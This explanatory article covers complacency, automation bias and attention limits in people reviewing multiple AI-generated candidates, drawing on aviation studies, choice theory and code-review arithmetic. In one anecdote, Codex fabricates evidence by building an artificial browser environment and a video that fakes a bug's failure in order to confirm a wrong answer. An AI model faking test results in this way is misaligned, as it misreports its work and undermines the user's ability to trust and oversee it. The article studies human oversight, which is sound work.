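# Complacency and divided attention in human review of AI-generated alternatives

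## What it means to review AI outputs that one did not write

In human review of AI-generated work, a person called the *reviewer* decides whether to use something that an AI system has made. The reviewer may accept the output, reject it or, if the system has returned several versions for the same task, pick one of them. Each of these versions is a *candidate*. An editor who picks one of five AI-written headlines is a reviewer, and so is a programmer who reads an AI-written change to a program before it goes live.

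Most of the examples come from programming, because programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that acts as well as answers. It opens and edits files, runs commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and minutes or hours later the agent returns a *diff*, a list of the lines it has added and removed. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, this work arrives as a draft pull request, a proposed change that needs someone's approval. GitHub's *Pick your agent* presents this as familiar work for reviewers, who can treat the agent's changes like a teammate's.

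Reviewing AI output is like reviewing a teammate's code, up to a point. Programmers have always reviewed code they did not write, and Gergely, in *New trend*, describes senior engineers who check the changes in two to five streams of work at once, often without having done the work themselves. But a team does not normally produce several versions of the same change. After first trying a feature that does this, the developer Reece remarked that nobody would ask a human assistant to code one thing twice and then keep the better version.

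Reviewers who did not write the code may still have done much of the thinking behind it, which makes it easier to review. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, points out that unexpected code takes a lot of work to review because the reviewer must first find out what it is for, whether the project needs it and whether the approach suits the project's plans. When Willison has already chosen the approach and written a detailed specification, confirming that the agent followed it takes much less time.

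### Several candidates for one task

*Best-of-N* generation means running the same request N times and keeping the best result. An AI model's output varies from run to run, so a task that fails on one attempt may succeed on another. In research, a program often selects the result. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers sample independent outputs in parallel, then take the majority answer, or the best output when they have a verifier. A verifier is a procedure that can score an output, such as a set of tests or a proof checker. Much everyday work has no verifier that covers everything the user cares about, so the reviewer has to take its place.

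Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can produce several solutions to one task for a developer to review. OpenAI launched it in May 2025 as an agent for working on many tasks in parallel, according to *Introducing Codex*, and added this feature, called best-of-N, in June. The announcement, which a user copied into the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, described the feature as a way to explore possible solutions quickly and pick the best approach. A developer who requests four attempts at fixing a bug that logs users out gets four separate diffs. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a range of one to four attempts per cloud task. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed the setting, under a command it labels experimental.

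Image generators made the same arrangement familiar to a wider public. A Midjourney user types a description and receives four images, according to Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide*. On the chat service Discord, the user separates a favourite from the grid with buttons marked U1 to U4. Midjourney also makes four videos from each video prompt by default, and users can lower this to two or one to save computing time. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, also returns sets of variations, according to *Generate images from text descriptions*.

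Other coding tools differ in whether the user or an AI compares the outputs. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a command that gives several models the same task, each in its own copy of the project. Cursor's *Worktrees* recommends it for comparing models and for trying multiple approaches to a hard change. Nothing enters the main copy until the user picks a result and applies it. A 2026 redesign added a parent agent that comments on the results, and the user can then pick one or have the agent merge parts of several. GitHub lets a developer assign its own Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to the same task. In Mux, the tool described in Coder's *Best of N*, a parent agent waits for all the attempts and combines them into one result. Mux users therefore have no alternatives to choose among, but they still need to check the result. A Cursor user who reads the parent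 agent's commentary and skips the diffs similarly relies on one AI output to judge the others.

Users disagree about whether several candidates are worth having. In the Cursor forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, one reply explained that models have different strengths and that a parallel run quickly shows which of them suits the task. The next user could not see the value. Under Cursor's announcement of its redesign, a user who missed the old version said that getting several proposals for a user interface had been a reason to use Cursor. People can compare interface designs by looking at them, as they can with pictures, but they cannot compare four diffs that way.

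A larger set of candidates also may not contain more ideas. *Near-identical candidates* differ in details such as variable names and line counts but share an approach, and often mistakes. Suppose all four attempts at the logout bug lengthen the time before a session expires, but the bug is in how the server reads its clock. A mistake present in every candidate is a *shared defect*, and the developer cannot find it by comparing the candidates with one another.

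Best-of-N, which produces several candidates for the same task, is easily mistaken for an agent *team*, in which a lead agent splits one task into parts, hands them to other agents and assembles their work. For the reviewer, the relevant difference is that a team delivers only one candidate. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a programming test, using two models at two levels of effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed by a statistically significant amount in only one of the four comparisons.

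### Choosing, checking and approving

"Review" covers three jobs that call for different judgements. One is choosing among candidates, where the reviewer compares them to decide which is best. One candidate can be the best even when all of them are wrong.

Checking means comparing a single candidate with the request. For code, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends running the right tests, confirming that the final behaviour matches what the user asked for, and reading the diff for bugs, risky patterns and regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). Choosing between candidates involves none of these steps, so a developer may compare four diffs carefully, prefer the shortest for sound reasons, and still not know whether it stops users from being logged out.

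Reviewers usually approve an agent's actions before its work is finished. An *approval prompt* is an agent's request for permission to take one action, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. The reviewer has to judge whether the action is safe and belongs to the task, often with no finished work to look at. Codex users can choose when the agent pauses to ask, and one of the settings is "never". A separate control, the sandbox, limits which files the agent can read or write.

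People combine these jobs in different ways. Willison switches off approvals for some agents when there is little risk of malicious instructions reaching them, and treats reviewing their code as a separate matter. Another developer might read every approval prompt and then merge the finished diff unread. The program could still be wrong, because an agent can write a faulty program using only harmless commands. One session can also involve several of these jobs. Under Cursor's announcement, one user complained about having to return to the chat several times to approve the scripts that set up each separate copy of the project, before there was any candidate to choose or check. A record of how often people click "approve" is therefore poor evidence of how well they check finished work.

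### Names for the ways review fails

All three jobs require time and effort to find out whether an output is right. A reviewer can see at a glance whether the bicycle in a picture is red, but may need an afternoon to find out whether a payment routine rounds correctly in every currency. Checking can also take more work than it seems to need. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change, reported that a test confirmed it, and on request produced a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu found the video convincing but had a doubt, and discovered only by repeating the test by hand that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. Luu still thought the exercise had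 saved a lot of time, since the next change Codex named was the right one.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. For example, a developer sees a test fail but decides that the test must be out of date because the agent has reported the job as done. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. A developer becomes complacent if they stop opening the diffs after a month of clean changes from an agent that still makes serious mistakes. Someone who only spot-checks a system that almost never fails, on work where a failure would do little harm, is not complacent. Judging whether a reviewer is complacent therefore requires knowing how often the system errs and how much harm the errors do, as well as how little the reviewer checked.

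The resulting mistakes are called omission errors and commission errors. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a developer overlooks a password left in plain text because an automatic code checker gave no warning. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice from the system, as when a developer deletes a function because an agent recommended removing it as unused, although another program depends on it. The two are easy to distinguish in a cockpit, where an instrument either raises an alarm or stays silent, but harder to distinguish when an agent describes faulty code as finished. A developer who merges that code has both followed bad advice and missed a fault that nobody flagged. A missed fault does not prove bias or complacency, since careful readers miss faults too.

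Most of this vocabulary comes from aviation. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines crew near Miami was busy with a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and the jet crashed in the Everglades. During that decade safety researchers began to use "complacency" to describe crews who assumed without checking that all was well. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced "automation bias" to describe the misuse of automated advice.

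In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial control rooms and flight decks, where designers automate what they can because they regard the human operator as unreliable. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not automate and must also watch the machine. Bainbridge argued that even a motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens, and that the skill needed to step in fades without practice. Another irony she described is the closest to reviewing AI output. If designers install a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, the operator cannot follow those decisions as they occur and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. The analogy is limited because Bainbridge's operator watched a continuous process in real time, whereas someone reviewing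 a diff can read it slowly, run it or send it back.

The reviewer may lack time because other agents are also working. *Parallel load* is the number of tasks or agents that one person supervises in the same period. If the person's total attention stays fixed while the load grows, each item gets less of it, which is called *attention dilution*. Researchers who study robot control use a related term, *fan-out*, for the number of machines that one person can keep busy. Fan-out doesn't measure how well the person judges the machines' work. Willison starts several agents at once but can focus on reviewing only one significant change at a time. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, told Gergely that he now runs parallel agents less than he used to because there is a limit to what his mind can review.

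The products let developers run several tasks at once and request several candidates for each. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*, suggests queuing three to five tasks before morning coffee, with two attempts at each, so that the developer returns to a choice of approaches for every task. If a developer instead starts five tasks and requests four candidates for each, the most that Codex permits, there will be 20 candidates to review. At 300 lines per candidate, that is 6,000 lines of code that the developer did not write.

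## What theories of choice and attention predict

A developer with 20 candidates to review can read all of them closely, read a few closely, or glance at each and pick one. Theories of choice and attention help explain when skimming saves time and does little harm, and when it lets serious mistakes through. This depends largely on how much the candidates differ and whether they contain the same mistakes.

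### What a reviewer gains by comparing

Suppose a developer can measure the value of an agent's candidates for one task in minutes of later work saved, and these values vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s minutes. Compared with picking a candidate at random, reading two and keeping the better one saves about 0.56s more minutes on average, and keeping the best of four saves about 1.03s more. Each further candidate adds less than the one before, because it helps only if it is better than all those already read.

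Reading takes time, however. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite an estimate that people who are concentrating read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At 30 lines a minute, a 300-line candidate takes ten minutes. The developer has to read one candidate anyway in order to check it, so comparing costs only the time spent on the others. For a varied set, with an illustrative s of 30 minutes, and a near-identical set, with an s of 5 minutes, the gains and costs are:

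| Candidates read | Average gain, varied set | Average gain, near-identical set | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| 2 | 17 min | 3 min | 10 min |
| 3 | 25 min | 4 min | 20 min |
| 4 | 31 min | 5 min | 30 min |

In the varied set, the second candidate is worth the time it takes to read, but the third takes ten minutes to read and adds value equivalent to only about eight. In the near-identical set, even the second isn't worth reading.

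The gain from choosing depends on the spread in quality among candidates for the same task. An agent may do well on some tasks and badly on others, yet produce four attempts of nearly equal quality at any one task. If the quality of two attempts at the same task has a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best of four gains only a third as much as it would if the attempts were independent. The table's figures also hold only if reading a candidate reveals its true value. If the developer's judgement has a correlation of only 0.5 with the true value, every gain halves, and even in the varied set the second candidate is no longer worth ten minutes of reading.

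In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. He argued that people lack the time and information to find the best option. If 80% of candidates are acceptable, independently of one another, a satisficer with four to choose from reads 1.25 of them on average. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a stopping rule can also be the best policy when inspecting each option takes time or effort. The searcher should continue only while the expected improvement on the best option so far outweighs the time or effort of inspecting the next. With the varied set, the developer should stop at the first candidate that is at least four minutes better than average. With the near-identical set, the developer should keep the first candidate unless it is about ten minutes worse than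 average, which happens about 2% of the time.

Satisficing works badly if the standard measures the wrong thing. In the logout example, a developer might accept the first diff that keeps a test user logged in for ten minutes. A diff that only lengthens the session would pass, even though the server would still misread its clock.

### Choosing when attention is costly

People can also read only part of an option, or look into one aspect of it and ignore the rest. The economic theory of *rational inattention* covers these cases. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies it to choices among a fixed set of options. The decision maker starts with beliefs about what each option is worth, decides what to find out and how precisely, and then picks the option that now seems best. Getting information takes more effort the more it reduces uncertainty, as if each yes-or-no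 question the person asked required additional effort.

Matějka and McKay prove that a person who makes the best use of costly information chooses option i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) ÷ [p₁ e^(v₁/λ) + p₂ e^(v₂/λ) + … + pₙ e^(vₙ/λ)]

Here vᵢ is the true value of option i, λ (lambda) is the cost of a unit of information, and pᵢ is the person's initial leaning, meaning the probability that they would choose option i before learning anything about this particular case. When λ is close to zero, the person almost always picks the most valuable option. When λ is very large, the choice depends almost entirely on the initial leaning.

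Suppose a developer has two candidates and leans towards the first by 70 to 30. The second is better by 1, and each unit of information takes effort worth 5. The weight on the first candidate is 0.7 and the weight on the second is 0.3 × e^(1/5), or about 0.37, so the developer still picks the first about 66% of the time (0.7 ÷ 1.07). This is reasonable, because finding out for certain which of two equally likely candidates is better would take effort worth about 3.5, and the answer could not be worth more than 1.

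In Matějka and McKay's model, a person's leaning follows from their beliefs and the cost of information, so a weak opinion can produce a 70–30 leaning when that cost is high. If the developer knows that one candidate is worth 1 more than the other and thinks there is a 52% chance that it is the first, the best strategy at a cost of 5 produces the 70–30 leaning. If the developer thinks the chance is about 55%, the best strategy at the same cost is to take the first candidate without looking at either. A slight hint, such as the order of the candidates or a remark by the agent, could therefore settle the choice.

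People examine alternatives more carefully when the stakes are higher. If the difference in value between the candidates is 10 instead of 1, and the developer still starts with a 52% belief that the first is better, the developer picks the first candidate only about 13% of the time when it is worse. Multiplying all the values by ten has the same effect as cutting the effort per unit of information to a tenth, so a test that quickly reveals the difference between two diffs can help as much as a warning that the choice is important.

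Matějka and McKay also show that a person who knows two options to be worth the same treats them as one. A developer who knows that four diffs make the same change loses nothing by reading only one of them, but finding out that they are the same may itself take some reading.

In another of their examples, a traveller can take a train, a red bus or a blue bus. The train is worth 0.5 for certain. Each bus is worth 1 if fast and 0 if slow, with equal odds. When learning the speeds takes effort, the traveller concentrates on choosing between the buses and pays less attention to whether either beats the train. If the buses' speeds are unrelated and λ is 0.4, the formula implies that the traveller takes a bus about 85% of the time, compared with 75% under full information. For a reviewer, the train corresponds to rejecting every candidate and doing the work by hand. A reviewer who is busy comparing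 candidates may likewise reject the whole set too rarely.

Even a careful reviewer can save attention in this way, but it works well only if the reviewer's beliefs are roughly right. A developer who wrongly believes that an agent puts its best attempt first will save attention in the same way but get worse results.

### Mistakes that every candidate shares

Comparing candidates can help only if at least one is good. If each of four candidates independently has a 20% chance of containing a serious defect, all four are bad only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). A developer who could always recognise a good candidate would therefore almost never merge a bad one.

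Suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a misreading of the request that affects all four attempts. All four are then bad about 15% of the time. Picking at random still gives a bad attempt 20% of the time, and even perfect comparison reduces that only to about 15%.

A shared misreading also makes agreement among the candidates less reassuring. Suppose the developer sees all four behave alike, and any defect found in only some of them would have made them behave differently. If defects are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is at most about 0.4%. With the shared misreading it is 18%, only slightly below the 20% chance that a single unchecked candidate is wrong.

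*Effective sample size* converts N correlated AI attempts into an equivalent number of independent ones. It equals N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, which has to be measured. For majority voting on competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.91, between two answers from the same small model to questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Thirty such answers count as 1.1. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so four of them would count as about 1.4.

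The correlation in the invented example with the shared misreading is about 0.7, so the assumption is not extreme by this standard. But rough estimates by small models differ greatly from diffs by leading coding agents, and studies of code are more relevant.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then grouped the rest into sets of three or five and let the majority decide each test. Sets from a single model achieved only 0.27 and 0.24 of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models raised the figure to 0.44, but varying the prompts made little difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which a hurried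 reviewer is also unlikely to try.

A set of programs can have low independence and still perform well. In the same study, sets of five programs from one model passed every test 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed sets. The fraction measures how much voting adds to the programs' own reliability, so a developer may still do better with several attempts from a strong model than with a mixture that includes weak ones. Models from strong developers may also be similar to each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

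Human programmers share mistakes too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using several models and three programming languages. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and two or more programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

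Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical error. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. A reviewer comparing two of these programs, one in Python and one in Rust, would see very different code with the same error.

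Ron and colleagues still consider multiple versions worthwhile. When they took the majority result from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting removed its effect entirely, but the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their members had the same fault.

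In other kinds of work, repeated attempts differ in useful ways. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses an earlier result in which majority voting raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Voting can raise scores when the wrong attempts contain different errors. But in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of models on legal documents, voting over the responses to three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

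A vote is also a poor stand-in for a capable reviewer. If only one of four candidates is right, the majority outvotes it, but a developer with a good test can find it. Voting studies may therefore understate how much several candidates help a reviewer who checks them properly.

### Dividing an hour among twenty candidates

The developer would need 200 minutes to read the 6,000 lines in the 20 candidates at 30 lines a minute. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, so one agent could produce those lines in 30 to 43 minutes.

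Suppose the developer has only an hour. A formula from search theory, which Bernard Koopman and others developed for the US Navy during the Second World War, roughly estimates what the developer will find. If a searcher has the same chance of finding a hidden object in every minute of looking, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/T), where T is the average time to find it. If T is ten minutes for a defect in a diff, again as an illustration, a developer who spends three minutes on each of the 20 candidates would find 26% of their defects. A developer who picks one candidate for each of the five tasks and spends 12 minutes on it would find 70% of the defects in those five candidates.

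Only defects left in the five candidates that the first developer merges can do harm, because the other 15 are discarded. Looking at four times as many candidates may therefore turn up more defects in total without leaving fewer in the merged code. If each candidate independently has a 20% chance of a defect, a developer who skims four candidates and picks one that seems clean still merges a defective one about 16% of the time. A developer who reads one candidate for 12 minutes, and has any defect that turns up fixed, merges a defective one 6% of the time.

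Skimming four AI-generated candidates does less damage when they share a defect, because the developer has four chances to notice it. In principle, three minutes on each candidate could reveal a shared defect as often as 12 minutes on one. In practice, a developer who starts each diff at the top reads only the first 90 lines of each and misses a shared defect on line 200.

The formula favours spreading attention across tasks, because a developer finds the most defects in the first minutes on each one. A developer who spent the whole hour on one of five tasks would find nearly all of its defects and none in the other four, an average of 20%. By dividing the hour equally, the developer would find 70%. The best division is unequal when the stakes differ. If a defect in one task would do ten times as much harm as a defect in any of the others, the developer should spend about 30 minutes on that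 task and about seven on each of the rest, which would find 95% of the defects in the important task and 52% in the others. The seven-minute reviews might look careless to someone who saw only those, even though they are part of the best division of the hour.

The assumption of a constant chance per minute of finding a defect is crude. Some defects are obvious, but others are invisible until the reviewer has understood the whole change. Reviewers find none of these less visible defects in the first few minutes, so short reviews catch even fewer of them than the formula suggests.

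### How many agents one person can supervise

Agents finish at different times, so a developer usually reviews one task while others continue. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) calculates fan-out for robots from two quantities. *Neglect tolerance* is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *interaction effort* is roughly how long the person spends on the robot at each visit. Fan-out is neglect tolerance divided by interaction effort, plus one.

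Suppose a coding agent can work usefully for 20 minutes without attention. If each review takes five minutes, a developer can supervise five agents (20 ÷ 5 + 1). While the developer reviews one agent's work, the other four keep working. If each review takes 15 minutes, the developer can supervise only about two (20 ÷ 15 + 1 ≈ 2.3).

Olsen and Goodrich warn that real fan-out is lower than the formula predicts. Interaction effort rises as people add robots, because they have to remember what each robot was doing and what it can do. If every additional agent added one minute to each five-minute review, as the developer worked out which task it was, fan-out would drop from five to between three and four. The task can also limit fan-out. Robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way, much as agents do if they edit the same file.

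Most interaction effort is mental, which makes it hard to observe. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore calculate it from measurements of how long robots stay active and how many a person can operate. Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three coding sessions at once. If we assume that their agents worked unattended for 20 minutes at a time and that the developers kept all three busy, Olsen and Wood's formula would put each visit at ten minutes, including the time spent remembering what the agent was doing. However, developers may let finished agents wait.

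The main problem with fan-out as a measure for reviewers is that skimming raises it. A developer who cuts reviews from 15 minutes to five can supervise five agents instead of two and review 12 tasks an hour instead of four. Under the search formula, the share of defects found falls from 78% to 39%. If one task in five contains a defect, the developer misses about 1.5 defects an hour instead of about 0.2, which is about eight times as many for three times as much work.

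In Olsen and Goodrich's examples, some robot failures are easy to notice because the robot stops at an obstacle. They also note that a robot can seem to be making good progress while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can finish on time with a plausible but wrong diff, and a measure that counts busy agents will record it as a success.

### When too little checking counts as complacency

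Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that someone monitoring automated systems is complacent. A person with several things to watch has to look away from each some of the time, and will miss some failures even with the best possible schedule of checks. Moray and Inagaki therefore reserved the word "complacent" for people who check less often than that schedule requires. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of poor design.

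The search formula can show what an optimal review schedule might look like. Suppose that 20% of an agent's diffs contain a defect, that missing a defect adds two hours of work later, and that finding it during review adds none. At first, each minute of reading saves the developer about 2.4 minutes of expected later work. The return falls as the developer reads on, because any defect is increasingly likely to have been found already. After about nine minutes, another minute of reading saves less than a minute of work, so the developer should stop. Even with this optimal schedule, the developer finds only 58% of the defects.

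If only 2% of the diffs are defective and the harm per defect is the same, reading them is not worthwhile. But if each defect wastes 20 hours instead of two, the best reading time is nine minutes again.

Other waiting tasks also change the optimal review time. If each minute spent on them would save two minutes of later work, the developer with the 20% defect rate should stop reading after less than two minutes, which finds only one defect in six. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, the developer has not been complacent, even though most of the defects get through. Giving the developer fewer tasks might solve this problem, but telling them to concentrate would not.

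The standard is hard to apply in practice because reviewers seldom know the true error rate, and skimming makes it harder to learn. If a developer reviews 30 diffs with a method that catches every defect and finds nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident (at the 95% level) that fewer than 10% of such diffs are defective. If the reviews were three-minute skims that catch 26% of defects, the same clean record is compatible with a defect rate as high as 37%. A developer who overlooks this difference will then read even less. Each decision to skim may look sensible given what the developer believes about the error rate, even as that belief becomes less accurate.

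Formulas cannot show how people behave. Reviewers do not calculate the value of another minute, and nobody has established that they miss defects at the rate the search formula implies, or that their first impressions work like the leanings in Matějka and McKay's model. A two-minute review could come from a good estimate of the risks, from fatigue or from misplaced trust. To tell these apart, researchers need experiments in which they know where the faults are and can vary the system's reliability and the amount of other work people have. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

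## Experiments on monitoring machines while attention is divided

Much of the research on complacency builds on a flight-simulator experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). The experiment tested whether people miss the failures of an automatic system when they have other work to do. Volunteers performed three tasks at once on a personal computer, in four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges.

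*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report on the same comparison with 24 volunteers, describes the engine task. Four gauges showed temperatures and pressures. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one pointer shifted away from the middle of its scale. Usually the automation detected the shift, a red light came on, and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press the right key before the fault disappeared.

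For half of the volunteers, the automation's reliability stayed constant. In each ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and nine for others, leaving two or seven for the person to find. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The two groups therefore had the same number of failures to find on average, and differed only in whether the reliability changed.

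In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's failures they caught. After that, the group with constant reliability did much worse. Over the whole experiment, it caught about 33% of the failures, compared with about 82% for the group with variable reliability. The automation handled an average of 72% of the malfunctions in both groups, so person and machine together would have caught about 81% with constant reliability and 95% with variable reliability.

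The researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the engine task was automated, but warned that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. The volunteers who missed more failures did not perform significantly better at the other two tasks, so they seem to have gained nothing by ignoring the gauges, even if doing so seemed a sensible way to follow the instructions. During practice, they had been as good as the other group at finding malfunctions by hand.

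People who had to catch seven failures in ten minutes did not catch a significantly larger share than people who had to catch two, although the theory of optimal checking predicts that people should look more often at a system that fails more often. However, each subgroup had so few people that the experiment could have detected only a large difference. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automation off and left the volunteers to correct every malfunction themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

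In a second experiment, monitoring the engine gauges was the volunteers' only task. They caught nearly all the failures, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This is the most important result for people who supervise several AI agents, because it separates the effect of trusting a machine from the effect of being busy. The gauges and the imperfect automation were the same in both experiments, but volunteers supervised the automation badly only when they also had other tasks.

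In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and left the other two to the volunteers. Automating the gauges or the fuel made volunteers better at keeping the target centred, and they showed no lasting loss of skill when they took the automated task back. When asked afterwards what the automation had done wrong, they reported between 25% and 50% of its deviations, depending on the task. The researchers deliberately did not ask after every block, so that the volunteers would not start looking for deviations.

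### Single failures, long sessions and experts

Most cockpit equipment is far more reliable than an automatic system that fails twice in ten minutes. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman published an experiment in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Volunteers who were also busy with other tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than if it came in the first ten. Because each person faced only one failure, the experiment gives a less precise estimate than one with dozens of failures per person, but it is closer to working with a system that usually performs well. A developer reviewing an agent's first bad change after a series of good ones is in a similar position.

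*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. In an experiment that Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman published in 2005, experienced air traffic controllers looked for conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to one another. They were more likely to find a conflict by hand than with an automatic aid that failed to point it out. Controllers who missed the conflict had also looked at the radar display less often.

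Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these results to how people divide their attention. In their model, complacency depends on the person, the situation and the automation together, so a reviewer who is careful with one agent may not be careful with four. "Simple practice" here means more time at the same task, so other kinds of training might still help.

Aviation incident reports support the same conclusion. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 incidents that pilots and others reported to a US safety database between 1986 and 1992. The most common error of awareness was a failure to monitor, and the most common reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. These reports cannot show how often distracted crews noticed a problem in time, because those flights seldom lead to a report.

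People do not always rely on automation. In Victor Riley's laboratory experiments, summarised by Gawron, students could hand a simple sorting task to an automatic system. Only 35% did so under normal conditions, and 50% when they were busier. The proportion using the system did not drop when it began to fail. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept the automation on for the whole period of failure.

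### Whether "complacency" explains the misses

*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses complacency as its main example of what is wrong with much research on human error. Dekker and Hollnagel call complacency a *folk model*, an everyday notion about the mind that researchers have adopted without breaking it down into things they can measure. They argue first that it replaces one label with another. If investigators conclude that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, and the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency, they have explained nothing. They also argue that no observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They would rather study how people perform than guess at their state of mind.

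The criticism that complacency is merely inferred from a missed failure applies more to many accident reports than to the simulator experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted in advance that people would miss more failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant, and the results could have contradicted them. They also compared groups with the same tasks and instructions, so they did not have to infer complacency from a single missed failure.

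The researchers did not measure the state of mind that was supposed to cause the misses. They borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a *premature cognitive commitment*, in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning it if it keeps behaving in the same way. But the volunteers with variable reliability may have done better simply because their automation became noticeably worse every 20 minutes, which could have made them check the gauges again whatever they believed about it.

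Attempts to measure complacency as a personal trait have the same difficulty. Researchers developed a questionnaire with 20 statements about trust in machines such as cash dispensers. In a study of 40 students that Gawron describes, those with high scores were worse at supervising an automated system, as the theory predicts. But they were also worse at the manual joystick task, which trust in automation can't easily explain. They also reported being more easily bored and more absent-minded, so the questionnaire may have picked out people whose attention wanders.

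Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is weaker against a definition based on behaviour, such as Moray and Inagaki's. Researchers can count how often someone looks at a gauge or opens a diff, as Metzger and Parasuraman did with eye movements, and compare that with how often the system fails. The definition describes a pattern without claiming to explain it. Explaining why a developer opened only three of the last 40 diffs still requires finding out whether the developer trusted the agent, was tired, or had four other agents waiting.

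### When faults are rare

Even without automation, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people give up sooner on each picture after a long run of pictures without a target.

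Although the miss rate rises as faults become rarer, fewer faults get through overall. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 diffs and misses faults at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If half of the diffs are faulty, 35 faults get through, but if 1% are faulty, only three do. A more reliable agent is still much safer, but because the reviewer catches a smaller fraction of its faults, halving the agent's fault rate may not halve the number of faults in the merged code.

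In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff challenged the idea that people fail to see rare targets. Their 20 volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among up to 18 objects. Only half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
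| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

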